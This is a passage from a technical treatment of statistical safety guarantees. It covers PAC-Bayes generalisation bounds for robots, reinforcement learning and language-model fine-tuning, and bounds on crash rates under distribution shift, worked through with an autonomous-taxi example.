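The trial counts in the previous section apply to a finished policy tested on fresh trips. A policy's record on the trips it was trained on is much weaker evidence, because training selects whatever did best on them. Suppose the taxi service tries 1,000 candidate policies on the same 200 simulated trips, and every candidate crashes on 2 per cent of trips in the long run. About 18 of them will complete all 200 trips without a crash by luck. For each of those 18, the rule of three would give a failure probability of no more than 1.5 per cent, when the true figure is 2 per cent.

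A generalisation bound corrects for this kind of selection. It puts an upper limit on how much worse an agent can do in new environments than in its training environments, provided that both are independent draws from one distribution. Classical bounds grow with the number of parameters and usually guarantee nothing for large neural networks. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") depend instead on how far training moved the agent from a starting point that the developer fixed in advance.

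### From policies to hypotheses

Statisticians developed these bounds for supervised learning, in which a learner chooses a hypothesis, a function that assigns a label to each input, and incurs a loss when the label is wrong. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied them to robots by treating a whole run as one prediction. The environment is the input, the policy determines the hypothesis, and the robot's path is the label. The loss measures how badly the run went, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each environment produces one number, however long the run or complicated the physics. Only the environments have to be independent, so the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way.

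The developer doesn't need to know the distribution of environments, but must be able to compute how well any candidate policy would have performed in each training environment. The taxi service can't do this from recorded trips alone, because each recording shows how other drivers reacted to one policy, and those drivers would have reacted differently to another. The service would have to replay its trips in a simulator, and the certificate would then cover only simulated trips.

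The method has three steps. Before seeing any data, the developer fixes a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies. The developer then draws N environments and uses them to choose a second distribution P, the posterior, which need not come from Bayes' rule. On each run the robot follows a policy drawn at random from P. Finally, the developer computes the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the environments,

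kl(Ĉ, C) ≤ [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / N.

Here Ĉ is the average cost in the training environments and C is the expected cost in new ones. The function kl(q, p) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p, which equals q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]. The certificate is the largest C that satisfies the inequality. A poor prior loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

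*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) sets out in general form the steps that most proofs of PAC-Bayes bounds share. Suppose a single policy, fixed before the data are seen, has true failure probability p and observed failure rate p̂. The quantity exp[N kl(p̂, p)] is very large when p̂ is far from p, but its average over all possible samples is at most 2√N. The same limit holds after averaging over policies drawn from the prior, because the prior does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the prior average for the actual sample is at most 2√N/δ.

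For any function f, the average of f under the posterior P is at most KL(P‖P₀) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the prior P₀. Setting f to N kl(p̂, p) and dividing by N gives the right-hand side of the bound. Since kl is convex, its value at the average rates is no larger than its average value, which gives the left-hand side. The only probabilistic step, Markov's inequality, comes before P is introduced, so the bound holds for every posterior at once, including one the developer chooses to make the bound small.

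If the prior spreads its weight equally over a list of L policies, the KL term for choosing one of them is ln L. A KL of 10 therefore corresponds to picking one policy from a list of about 22,000.

### Certified and measured performance of robots

Majumdar and colleagues train by minimising a simpler and slightly weaker form of the bound, the training cost plus a square-root penalty:

C ≤ Ĉ + √{[KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N}.

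They then use the kl form to compute the final certificate. Their first robot was a simulated ground vehicle that had to steer between 20 to 40 cylinders using a depth sensor. A second experiment trained a neural network to choose where a simulated arm should grasp an object. For the third, they trained obstacle avoidance for a small drone in simulation and then flew the real drone. All the certificates hold with 99 per cent confidence:

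| Task | Training environments | Certified success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle, 50 candidate policies | 100 | 82.2 per cent | 91.3 per cent |
| Ground vehicle, 50 candidate policies | 10,000 | 90.4 per cent | 91.7 per cent |
| Grasping, neural network | 2,000 | 70.6 per cent | 82.0 per cent |
| Drone, 100 candidate policies | 1,000 | 88.6 per cent | 18 of 20 flights |

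With 10,000 environments, the ground vehicle's certified performance is within about a percentage point of its true performance. The penalty also seems to have improved the grasping policy, since an identical network trained without it succeeded on only about 78 per cent of new objects.

The drone result is encouraging, but 18 successes in 20 flights are compatible with any true success rate from about 68 to 99 per cent. The real flights were also not drawn from the simulated distribution, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. The drone had no sensor for detecting obstacles, so motion-capture cameras tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer simulated the depth readings.

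*PAC-Bayes Control* counts each run as a failure or a success, so its certificates bound the probability of failure, which is the kind of bound the taxi service needs. But the failure rates they bound are around 10 to 30 per cent.

### The same bound with no failures

Suppose the taxi service trains in 1,000 environments, ends with a KL of 10 and no crashes, and wants 99 per cent confidence. With Ĉ = 0, the left-hand side of the bound becomes −ln(1 − C), which is almost equal to C when C is small. On the right, ln(2√1,000/0.01) is 8.75, so

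C ≤ (10 + 8.75) / 1,000 ≈ 1.9 per cent.

For a bound of one in a million, the same calculation requires about 24 million environments without a crash.

If the service instead tests its finished policy on held-out trips, which were not used in training, 1,000 clean trips give a bound of 0.46 per cent. As the previous section showed, 4.6 million clean trips are enough for a bound of one in a million. The held-out test needs fewer trips because its bound has to hold for only one policy, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound has to hold for every policy that training might have produced.

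A better proof could remove only part of the difference. Foong and colleagues show that, when there are no failures, no bound from this general family can go below about [KL + ln(1/δ)]/N. In the example, a bound at this limit would still require 14.6 million environments. A KL of zero would reduce this to 4.6 million, but the KL is zero only when the posterior equals the prior, which means the data had no influence on the policy and the training set serves as a held-out test.

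The argument for PAC-Bayes is that it doesn't require holding data back from training, and a robotics laboratory with 2,000 objects may not want to set half of them aside. It is less clear how much this helps. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, with small data sets, PAC-Bayes certificates were significantly tighter than test-set bounds, including the exact binomial one. Foong and colleagues studied artificial classification tasks with 30 to 60 examples and tuned both the prior and the form of the bound to the tasks. PAC-Bayes was competitive with a commonly used approximate test-set bound, but the exact binomial bound still gave better guarantees. Both results can be right, because the harm from holding data back depends on how much the learner would have gained from training on it. For neural networks in general, *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness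 of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds as significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data.

In the grasping experiment, Majumdar and colleagues tried their policy on 1,000 further objects, and it succeeded on 82.0 per cent. An exact binomial calculation from those 1,000 trials alone certifies a success rate of at least about 79 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. At the same confidence, the bound from the 2,000 training objects was 70.6 per cent.

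For a target of one in a million, scarce data is no longer a reason to prefer PAC-Bayes, because a service with the 24 million environments that the PAC-Bayes bound requires could hold back 4.6 million for testing and still train on more than 19 million.

### Certificates for reinforcement learning

Many agents learn from long runs, and the developer may want to use the individual steps as data even though each step affects the next. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that the basic PAC-Bayes inequality assumes bounded losses and independent data, and that typical reinforcement learning violates both assumptions.

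Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, replace independence between steps with a condition on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the agent's situation no longer depends noticeably on where it started. Let V be the expected total reward of a run, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, and let V̂ be its estimate from T runs of H steps. Let R be the largest reward in one step and τ a scaled version of the mixing time. With probability at least 1 − δ,

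V ≥ V̂ − R √{τ (1 − γ²ᴴ) [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2/δ)] / [T (1 − γ²)]}.

Slow mixing makes the data less informative, so the margin grows with the square root of τ. The number of runs this bound requires grows as 1/(1 − γ), which is a factor of 100 at the common setting of γ = 0.99. In earlier bounds it grew as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, a factor of 100 million at the same setting.

The experiments used simulated walking and running robots, with 100 runs of 500 steps for each certificate update and a confidence level of 90 per cent. The paper plots its certified values as curves of discounted reward and gives no failure probabilities. The certificates rose with performance, and on one robot, HalfCheetah, they became informative within 100,000 training steps. The formula makes them sensitive to the assumptions. With these settings, the largest possible discounted reward is about 99R. If the KL were 10, the margin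 would be about 2.5R for τ = 1 and about 80R for τ = 1,000.

Nobody knows τ for a realistic task, so Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards decays. An overestimate only loosens the certificate, but an underestimate can make it false. They sensibly reduce this risk by checking several signals and keeping the largest estimate so far, but the certificate still depends on an estimate that has no guarantee of its own. A rare hazard that builds up slowly, such as dirt accumulating on a taxi's sensor, might not affect the rewards of ordinary trips. The 90 per cent confidence also applies to each certificate separately, not jointly to the 50 or so that the algorithm computes in a million steps.

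The paper uses "safety" to mean that measured performance reliably predicts future performance, and explicitly distinguishes this from avoiding obstacles. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) adds a second kind of assurance by using neural networks whose structure keeps the controlled system stable. Stability can prevent a car from swerving more and more widely around its lane, but it doesn't ensure that the car avoids pedestrians.

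### Certificates for language models

Recent work obtains such bounds for language models, despite their billions of parameters, by certifying only the change that training made to an existing model and by making that change very small. The prior gives more weight to changes with shorter descriptions, so a change that takes C bits to write down has a KL of about C ln 2.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this idea to models trained on tasks where a program can check the answer, for instance by testing code the model wrote. The model picks its words partly at random, so they treat the random numbers as part of the input, which makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model. They train a large "teacher" update to a model with 4 billion parameters, then train a "student"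 to imitate it by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and then round each of those numbers to one of five values. The bound depends only on the student's update, so the teacher's complexity does not affect it.

At 95 per cent confidence, the certified accuracies were 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured ones and 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the original model. The paper's formula gives these margins:

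| Task | Training prompts | Description of the update | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

For database queries, a separate calculation for the three-level reward used in training gives a certified accuracy of 56 per cent. The measured accuracy was 64 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the original model.

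The database task is closer to an agent's work than the others, because the model can query the database for up to five turns before it answers. The theorem applies unchanged to such tasks if the environment is deterministic, because the whole exchange is still a fixed function of the prompt and the random numbers. It also applies if the environment responds randomly, provided the responses can be written as a fixed function of independent noise. Zhu and colleagues exclude live tools and environments that change between training and deployment. Those exclusions cover much of what people want agents to do, such as booking travel on live websites, where prices and layouts change.

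A second theorem in the same paper gives a bound that does not depend on the description length, provided the test prompts are held out and play no part in choosing the model. With 4,096 such prompts and 64 answers to each, the margin is about 2.4 points in every domain. In mathematics, holding out less than 1 per cent of the prompts would cut the margin from 10.9 points to 2.4.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. On one judge with 8 billion parameters, their most compact method shortens the description of the update from 576 bits to 80. The guarantee assumes that the monitored model, its instructions, its way of sampling answers and the mix of users' prompts stay the same after certification. The prompts may include attacks, but only in the same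 proportions as in the certification data.

Even at eighty bits, about the length of ten typed characters, certifying a very low error rate takes many examples. If the judge made no mistakes on its training data, their bound would still need about 75 million examples to certify an error rate of one in a million at 95 per cent confidence. A held-out test would need 3.0 million. For the mathematics model of Zhu and colleagues, even the sharper kl form of the bound would need about 5.4 billion prompts with no wrong answers.

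### Why averages are easier than rare failures

These bounds work well when the quantity of interest is neither very small nor very expensive to observe. The table below uses the same KL of 10 and 99 per cent confidence as the taxi example, for one policy that failed in 10 per cent of its training environments and another that never failed:

| Training environments | Bound after 10 per cent failures | Bound after no failures |
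|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.8 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| 100,000 | 10.6 per cent | 210 per million |
| 24 million | 10.04 per cent | 1 per million |

With 100,000 environments, the first bound is within 10% of the observed rate, which is accurate enough for most decisions about a grasping robot. The second bound is 210 times the taxi service's target. It is set only by the number of environments and the KL, so it doesn't show how often the policy actually crashes.

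A better prior would help. Engineers could train a policy on one dataset, centre the prior on it, and then adjust the policy slightly using a second dataset. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that PAC-Bayes is most useful when there are very many possible policies but the good ones lie close together, so a policy can reach them with a small KL divergence from the prior. At best, though, a better prior removes the extra trips needed to account for selecting the policy, and the 4.6 million trips of the held-out test are still needed.

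The random choice of policy causes a further problem, because the certificate covers only the average over policies. Suppose a posterior gives 99 per cent of its weight to policies that never crash and 1 per cent to policies that crash 100 times per million trips. The average is one crash per million, so a certificate for that rate would be correct. But if the service drew one policy and installed it in every car, there would be a 1 per cent chance that the whole fleet crashed at 100 times the target rate. The language-model bounds avoid this by certifying a single fixed model. Majumdar and colleagues note that developers may prefer a fixed policy where safety is critical, and leave that extension to future work.

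Minimising the bound doesn't teach an agent to avoid failures that are absent from its data either. The cautious and brisk taxi policies from the first section have 1 and 100 serious crashes per million trips, respectively. In 1,000 training trips, there is about a 90 per cent chance that neither crashes. Their training costs then differ only in delay and discomfort, where the brisk policy does better, and the penalty is smaller for whichever policy is closer to the prior. The method would probably choose the brisk policy unless the engineers had built their caution into the prior.

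## How far may deployment differ from the tests before a guarantee is lost?

The certificates in the last two sections cover trips from the tested distribution, but customers will take trips from a different one. To certify those trips, the taxi service has to assume a limit on how much the two distributions differ, and the value of the certificate depends mostly on that assumption. The same clean test record can support a bound of either 10 or 12,000 serious crashes per million deployed trips, depending on how the service measures the difference.

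Let A be the set of scenarios in which a fixed policy has a serious crash. If A has probability at most one in a million under the tested distribution Q, how large can its probability be under the deployed distribution P?

### Limits on how probabilities change

The total variation distance limits the difference in probability for every event, including a serious crash, so

P(A) ≤ Q(A) + TV(P, Q).

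A distance of 0.001 therefore allows about one serious crash per thousand trips.

For the KL divergence, sort all trips into two groups, crashes and the rest. Merging outcomes can't increase a KL divergence, so

kl(P(A), Q(A)) ≤ KL(P‖Q),

where kl is the two-outcome divergence from the previous section. With Q(A) at one in a million and a KL divergence of 0.1, the largest P(A) that satisfies this is about 1.2 per cent. The bound rules out nothing once the divergence reaches ln(1/Q(A)), which is 13.8 here, because a world made up entirely of the test distribution's crash trips lies at exactly that distance from Q.

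The third measure uses the density ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), which is how many times more often scenario x occurs in deployment than in the tests. The chi-square divergence χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over test trips. Let 1_A equal 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise. Then P(A) − Q(A) is the average, over test trips, of (1_A − Q(A))(w − 1), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

P(A) ≤ Q(A) + √{Q(A) [1 − Q(A)] χ²}.

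A chi-square divergence of 0.1 allows 317 serious crashes per million trips.

Finally, the service could assume that no scenario is more than M times as likely in deployment as in the tests. Adding up the probabilities of all the crash scenarios gives

P(A) ≤ M Q(A).

With M = 10, the bound is one in 100,000.

### Limits on how far scenarios move

The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance that scenarios must be moved to turn Q into P. The distance between two scenarios can be measured, for example, as the largest change in any road user's position, in metres. If a loss changes by at most L per metre, its average differs between P and Q by at most L times the Wasserstein distance.

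A crash indicator has no such L, because moving a cyclist by a millimetre can turn a miss into a crash. The usual remedy is a smooth loss that equals 1 in a crash and falls steadily to 0 at a distance r from the nearest crash scenario. Let A_r be the failure set enlarged to include every scenario within r of a crash. Since the smooth loss has a slope of 1/r and is zero outside A_r,

P(A) ≤ Q(A_r) + W/r,

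where W is the Wasserstein distance. If no scenario moves by more than r, which is a limit on the ∞-Wasserstein distance, then P(A) ≤ Q(A_r), with no second term.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of change. Every scenario may move by up to r, and then a fraction t of the probability may move anywhere. For a crash, the result amounts to P(A) ≤ Q(A_r) + t. Because t has the same effect as a total variation distance, it must be below one in a million for the bound to be useful to the taxi service.

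Suppose that, besides the one crash, 50 test trips per million come within half a metre of a serious crash. The table shows how many serious crashes per million deployed trips each assumption allows, first for this policy and then for one that crashes one-hundredth as often in the tests but has the same number of near-crashes.

| Assumption | Bound on P(A) | Q(A) = 1 per million | Q(A) = 0.01 per million |
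|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.001 | Q(A) + TV | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| KL divergence at most 0.1 | from kl(P(A), Q(A)) ≤ 0.1 | 11,900 | 7,900 |
| Chi-square divergence at most 0.1 | Q(A) + √(Q(A) χ²), nearly | 317 | 32 |
| Density ratio at most 10 | 10 Q(A) | 10 | 0.1 |
| No scenario moves more than 0.5 m | Q(A_r), r = 0.5 m | 51 | 50 |
| Average move at most 0.01 mm | Q(A_r) + W/r, r = 0.5 m | 71 | 70 |

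An average move of a hundredth of a millimetre can do the damage shown in the last row because the worst case leaves most scenarios alone and moves only those nearest to failure, each to the closest failure. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) works out this worst case exactly. If the 50 near-crashes are spread evenly over the half-metre, the worst case moves about 45 of them by an average of 22 centimetres, for a total of 46 crashes per million.

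### Why only the density ratio scales with rarity

A hundredfold improvement in the test results improves the density-ratio bound a hundredfold, the chi-square bound tenfold, and the KL bound by only a third. It leaves the other bounds almost unchanged.

The first four bounds are all attained by one kind of shift, which multiplies the probability of every crash scenario by the same factor and scales down everything else slightly to compensate. Under the table's assumptions, the factor can be about 1,000 for total variation, 11,900 for KL and 317 for chi-square. These three measures are totals or averages over all trips, and crash trips are such a small part of the total that multiplying their probability by a thousand barely changes it. The density ratio, by contrast, applies to each scenario separately, however rare. Because this shift attains the bounds, the service cannot tighten them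 without a further assumption.

There is a middle ground between chi-square and the density ratio. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, derive a family of bounds that, in the notation used here, have the form

P(A) ≤ Q(A)^(1 − 1/α) × (average of w^α over test trips)^(1/α), for any α > 1.

They build on an identity from *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013), whose aim was to find bounds suited to rare events, since earlier bounds were suited to ordinary probabilities. At α = 2 the formula gives √{Q(A) (1 + χ²)}, which is weaker than the chi-square bound above (1,049 crashes per million instead of 317 when χ² is 0.1), but as α grows it approaches M Q(A). At α = 10, the bound on P(A) falls almost in proportion to Q(A). If the average of w¹⁰ were 1,000, the bound would be about 8 crashes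 per million. But that average depends almost entirely on the scenarios with the largest ratios, so estimating it is nearly as hard as estimating M.

Which shifts count as large also depends on the measure. Suppose a tenth of the test trips took place at night, and the service then operates only at night, with night trips otherwise unchanged. The total variation distance is 0.9, which allows serious crashes on up to 90 per cent of trips. The KL divergence is 2.3, which allows them on up to 20 per cent, and the chi-square divergence is 9, which allows them on up to 0.3 per cent. The density ratio is 10, so the crash rate cannot exceed ten times the test rate, or ten per million.

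Total variation works well for common failures. In *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, Clarke and Stellato (2026) stop an optimisation program early, with a guarantee that its answer is within 0.1 per cent of the best possible on at least 95 per cent of problems. They prove that a total variation shift of t lowers the guaranteed 95 per cent by at most t. A shift of 0.001 therefore lowers the guarantee to 94.9 per cent, which hardly matters, whereas the same shift can make the taxi service miss its target by a factor of a thousand.

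The Wasserstein distance has a similar weakness for very large losses. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) finds that the worst-case tail within a Wasserstein distance of a reference model is conservative, and that how fast it thins out does not depend on the reference model's tail. Moving a fraction t of trips to a loss of u dollars adds about t × u to the distance, so a limit of one dollar per trip allows a two-billion-dollar loss once in two billion trips, even if the reference model gives such losses zero probability. When KL divergence or a similar measure sets the limit instead, the worst case is more sensitive to the reference model's tail.

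### Pinsker's inequality and the environment-discovery bound

Many published guarantees start from a KL divergence and convert it to a total variation distance by Pinsker's inequality,

TV(P, Q) ≤ √[KL(P‖Q)/2].

Pinsker's inequality discards most of the information the KL divergence gives about rare events. For a divergence of 0.1, its right-hand side is 0.22, so P(A) could be as high as 22 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent under the two-outcome inequality. To guarantee a crash rate below two per million, the two-outcome inequality requires a divergence of at most about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Pinsker's inequality requires a divergence of at most 2 × 10⁻¹², which is about 200,000 times smaller.

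A recent example comes from Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, published in October 2025. Image classifiers often rely on coincidences in their training data, such as recognising waterbirds by the water behind them. The usual remedy is to train in several environments where the coincidence varies, but someone has to choose the environments. Matymov and colleagues instead learn a probability distribution Π over ways of altering the data, at the same time as they train the classifier. They then bound the classifier's error under any other distribution G of environments with KL(G‖Π) ≤ k:

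error under G ≤ training error under Π + PAC-Bayes penalty + √(k/2).

The last term is Pinsker's bound. The proof loses the information about rarity because it uses Hoeffding's lemma, which limits how much any quantity between 0 and 1 can fluctuate. That limit must hold even for a fair coin, whose variance is 1/4, while the variance of a one-in-a-million event is only about one in a million.

In one experiment, Matymov and colleagues trained on handwritten digits in five rotations, and the method learned a roughly uniform distribution over the five. If deployment used a single rotation, the KL divergence from a uniform distribution would be ln 5, or 1.6, and the last term would add 90 percentage points to the error bound. The measured accuracy on the worst rotation was 94.2 per cent, compared with 65.8 per cent for the same training objective with two fixed rotations. The method worked well,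 but the theorem explains very little of its success. A density ratio would have been more informative, because it is only 5 in this case, which means the error on any one rotation is at most five times the average. The paper leaves open how its guarantee relates to the worst case outside the training distribution.

For the taxi service, the square-root term alone exceeds the target unless k is below 2 × 10⁻¹², even with perfect training and unlimited data. Adversarial training that keeps traffic within a KL radius of recorded driving needs a similar conversion before that radius can limit a crash rate.

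### Events that the tests cannot produce

The bounds above use KL(P‖Q), which is infinite if deployment includes scenarios to which the tests give zero probability, as in the parked-van example. The chi-square divergence and the density ratio are also infinite in that case. A finite value for any of the three therefore requires that the tests could have produced everything that happens in deployment, which is a strong assumption.

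The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), can stay small. If it is at most 0.1, the two-outcome inequality with its arguments exchanged allows a crash rate of up to 9.5 per cent. The limit is the same even if Q(A) is zero, because 9.5 per cent of deployment trips could be of a kind that the tests never include, and the policy might crash on all of them. If a paper reports "a KL divergence of 0.1" without giving the order of the arguments, readers can't tell which bound applies.

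Total variation stays finite when deployment contains new scenarios, but a bound based on it has to include their whole probability as possible crashes. A bound based on the Wasserstein distance can be tighter if the new scenarios are close to old ones. For example, a cyclist in an unfamiliar position may be half a metre from a tested case, but an overturned lorry may not be close to anything in the tests. Aolaritei and colleagues say that a main reason for using their measure instead of one such as KL is that it can include new events.

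The service could also treat the two parts of deployment separately. If a fraction m of deployed trips are of kinds missing from the tests, and the density ratio is at most M on all the others, then

P(A) ≤ M Q(A) + m.

With M = 10 and one unfamiliar trip in 10,000, the bound is 110 crashes per million trips, of which 100 come from the unfamiliar trips. To certify one crash per million without knowing how the policy handles unfamiliar trips, the service would have to show that they make up less than one trip in a million. Alternatively, it can keep some of them out of deployment by confining its taxis to a mapped area and barring them from freeways, whatever customers request. These limits don't exclude hazards that appear without warning on permitted roads.

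### A bound with a term nobody can observe

Total variation is too strict in one respect, because it considers every event, including those that never affect the agent. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) is the classic attempt to improve on this. The paper is about classifiers, such as the part of a taxi's software that decides whether an object is a pedestrian. The classifier learns from labelled examples in a source domain (the tests) and then works in a target domain (deployment) with few or no labels.

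Let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce. For any two of them, compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. Half the "HΔH-divergence", written d, is the largest such difference. For every classifier h in H,

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + d/2 + λ,

where λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H achieves.

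To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The classifier h is wrong in the target only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most d/2 higher in the target than in the source, and they disagree in the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Developers can estimate d from unlabelled data, for example by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues point out that total variation and KL, by contrast, can't be estimated accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. But λ includes an error rate in the target, so measuring it requires target labels. Developers can't leave λ out either. If a hand signal means "stop" in one city and "go" in another, the images could have identical distributions, making d zero. A classifier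 that was perfect in the first city would still misread that signal every time in the second.

Rare failures raise two further problems. First, the taxi service would have to know that λ is below one in a million, which means already knowing that some classifier is almost perfect in deployment. Second, estimating d adds error. With a million unlabelled examples from each domain, the paper's formula would add about 7 percentage points for this error, even if H had a complexity (VC dimension) of only 10, far below that of a neural network. Reducing this to one in a million would take around 10¹⁶ examples.

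### Who can justify a radius?

All these bounds need a number for the largest difference between P and Q, often called the radius. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody can know the radius without prior knowledge. The paper's system plans a robot's path among moving obstacles by predicting where they will go and drawing regions around the predictions, sized so that the obstacles stay inside with a chosen probability. A generative model supplies synthetic prediction errors for current conditions, such as traffic density, and the system then enlarges the regions to allow for the model's inaccuracy. The radius determines how much larger they become.

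Rahaman and colleagues suggest several ways to choose the radius. An engineer can treat it as a safety margin and tune it. With a few recorded trajectories from deployment, the engineer can also estimate it directly or calculate it from the generative model's errors on those trajectories. For conditions with no data, Rahaman and colleagues pool data from the most similar conditions observed, which assumes that the new conditions behave like those.

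They tested the direct estimate and the calculation in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and a safety target of 90 per cent. Regions without the enlargement sometimes failed, while both enlarged versions were almost perfectly safe in all ten test environments. This is good evidence that a rough radius can help when the tolerated failure rate is 10 per cent, but it doesn't show that the radius was a valid upper limit. The calculation, for instance, bounds a root-mean-square distance, but the experiments use the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is a maximum and can be much larger.

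Aolaritei and colleagues also depart from their theory when choosing a radius. For images with added noise, the theory bases the radius on the steepest slope of the score function. This was too loose, so they used a small fixed value that gave the right coverage in practice. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, they tried a range of radii and identified those that reached 90 per cent coverage on the new photographs. This requires labelled data from deployment, and a service with enough of it could measure its failure rate directly.

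Data can reveal a large shift but are poor evidence against a small one. If one deployed trip in 100,000 belongs to a new and dangerous kind, the service needs about 300,000 trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A well-fitted traffic model can't rule out a small shift either. Its average log-loss on fresh recordings equals the KL divergence of real traffic from the model plus the entropy of real traffic, and nobody knows the entropy, so the loss alone doesn't show how large the divergence is.

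The most convincing radii come from how the service designs its tests and limits its operations. The night-only service knows its density ratio because it chose which trips to drop. Suppose instead that the service may open in any of ten cities and can draw test trips from each. If it tests on an equal mixture of the ten, any scenario is at most ten times as likely in one city as in the mixture. So M is 10 by construction, for each city and for any blend of them. To certify one crash per million trips in every city, the service needs a bound of one in ten million on the mixture, which takes 30 million trips without a crash. Ten separate tests of 3.0 million trips would take just as many, but with the mixture the service has a known ratio instead of a guess about the shift.

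If the service can't choose how deployment differs from the tests, it may still be able to measure the difference by counting how often each condition occurs in both. If snow falls on 1 test trip in 1,000 and 1 deployed trip in 100, the density ratio for snow is 10. Using this ratio requires snowy trips in deployment to be like those in the tests apart from their frequency. The service also has to check combinations of conditions. There may be no recorded trips in snow at night near a school, for example, in which case the ratio for that combination is unknown and might be the largest.

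The deployed distribution can also depend on the policy. Other drivers may learn that the taxis always give way and start cutting in front of them, and a new version of the policy might provoke different behaviour. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts of this kind to future work. A mixture of ten cities recorded before the taxis arrived would not include these reactions, so the ratio of 10 holds only if other road users keep behaving as they did in the recordings.

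## What is guaranteed when training covers the worst case in a fixed set?

A worst-case guarantee holds however much the probabilities of scenarios change, whereas the bounds in the last section required a limit on that change. If a policy's loss is at most m in every scenario of some set, its average loss is at most m under every distribution over that set. The taxi service would not have to know how often cyclists ride out of hidden driveways if its policy coped with every such cyclist in the set. But deployment has to stay inside the set, because the guarantee does not limit crashes in other scenarios.

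Some of these guarantees cover all small disturbances of recorded scenarios, and others cover a list of environments that the developer can specify in advance.

### Charging the adversary for each disturbance

Finding the worst disturbance of a scenario exactly is usually too hard. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the problem easier by charging the adversary for moving a scenario. For a recorded scenario z₀, they define the penalised worst-case loss

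φ(z₀) = max over z of [ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z₀)].

Here z is a disturbed version of the original scenario z₀, and ℓ(z) is the loss in z. The function c(z, z₀) measures how far z is from z₀ and can be half the squared distance between them. The penalty per unit of c is γ.

A certificate follows almost at once. By the definition of a maximum, ℓ(z) ≤ φ(z₀) + γ c(z, z₀) for every pair of scenarios. Pair the deployed scenarios with the tested ones in the cheapest way, and let ρ be a limit on the average moving cost, which is a form of the Wasserstein distance. Averaging over the pairs, and replacing the tested distribution by a sample of n scenarios, gives

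average loss in deployment ≤ γρ + (average of φ over the sample) + εₙ.

The last term allows for sampling error and shrinks as 1/√n. The bound holds, with the chosen confidence, for all parameter settings at once, so it also holds for the trained model. Training alternates between disturbing each example to raise its penalised loss and adjusting the model to lower it. This took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

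The bound holds for any γ, but using it requires computing φ. Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. When γ is greater than L, the quantity in brackets has a single peak, so a search that keeps moving uphill is sure to reach the maximum. With a smaller γ there may be several peaks, and the search may stop at a low one. No L exists for networks made of the common ReLU units, whose response has a kink at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the maximum for these networks is NP-hard, so the method covers only smooth losses.

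The guarantee covers only moderate disturbances because a high penalty γ keeps them small. At the adversary's best move, the slope of the loss equals γ times the distance moved, so no scenario moves further than the steepest slope divided by γ. Suppose the taxi service uses a smooth crash loss that rises from 0 to 1 over half a metre. The gentlest such curve has L = 16 per square metre and a steepest slope of 4 per metre, so with γ at least L, the adversary can move a scenario by at most 25 centimetres. The term γρ alone then exceeds one in a million unless the root-mean-square difference between deployed and tested scenarios is less than 0.35 millimetres. Reducing εₙ to one in a million would take about a trillion examples, even if its constants were as small as 1.

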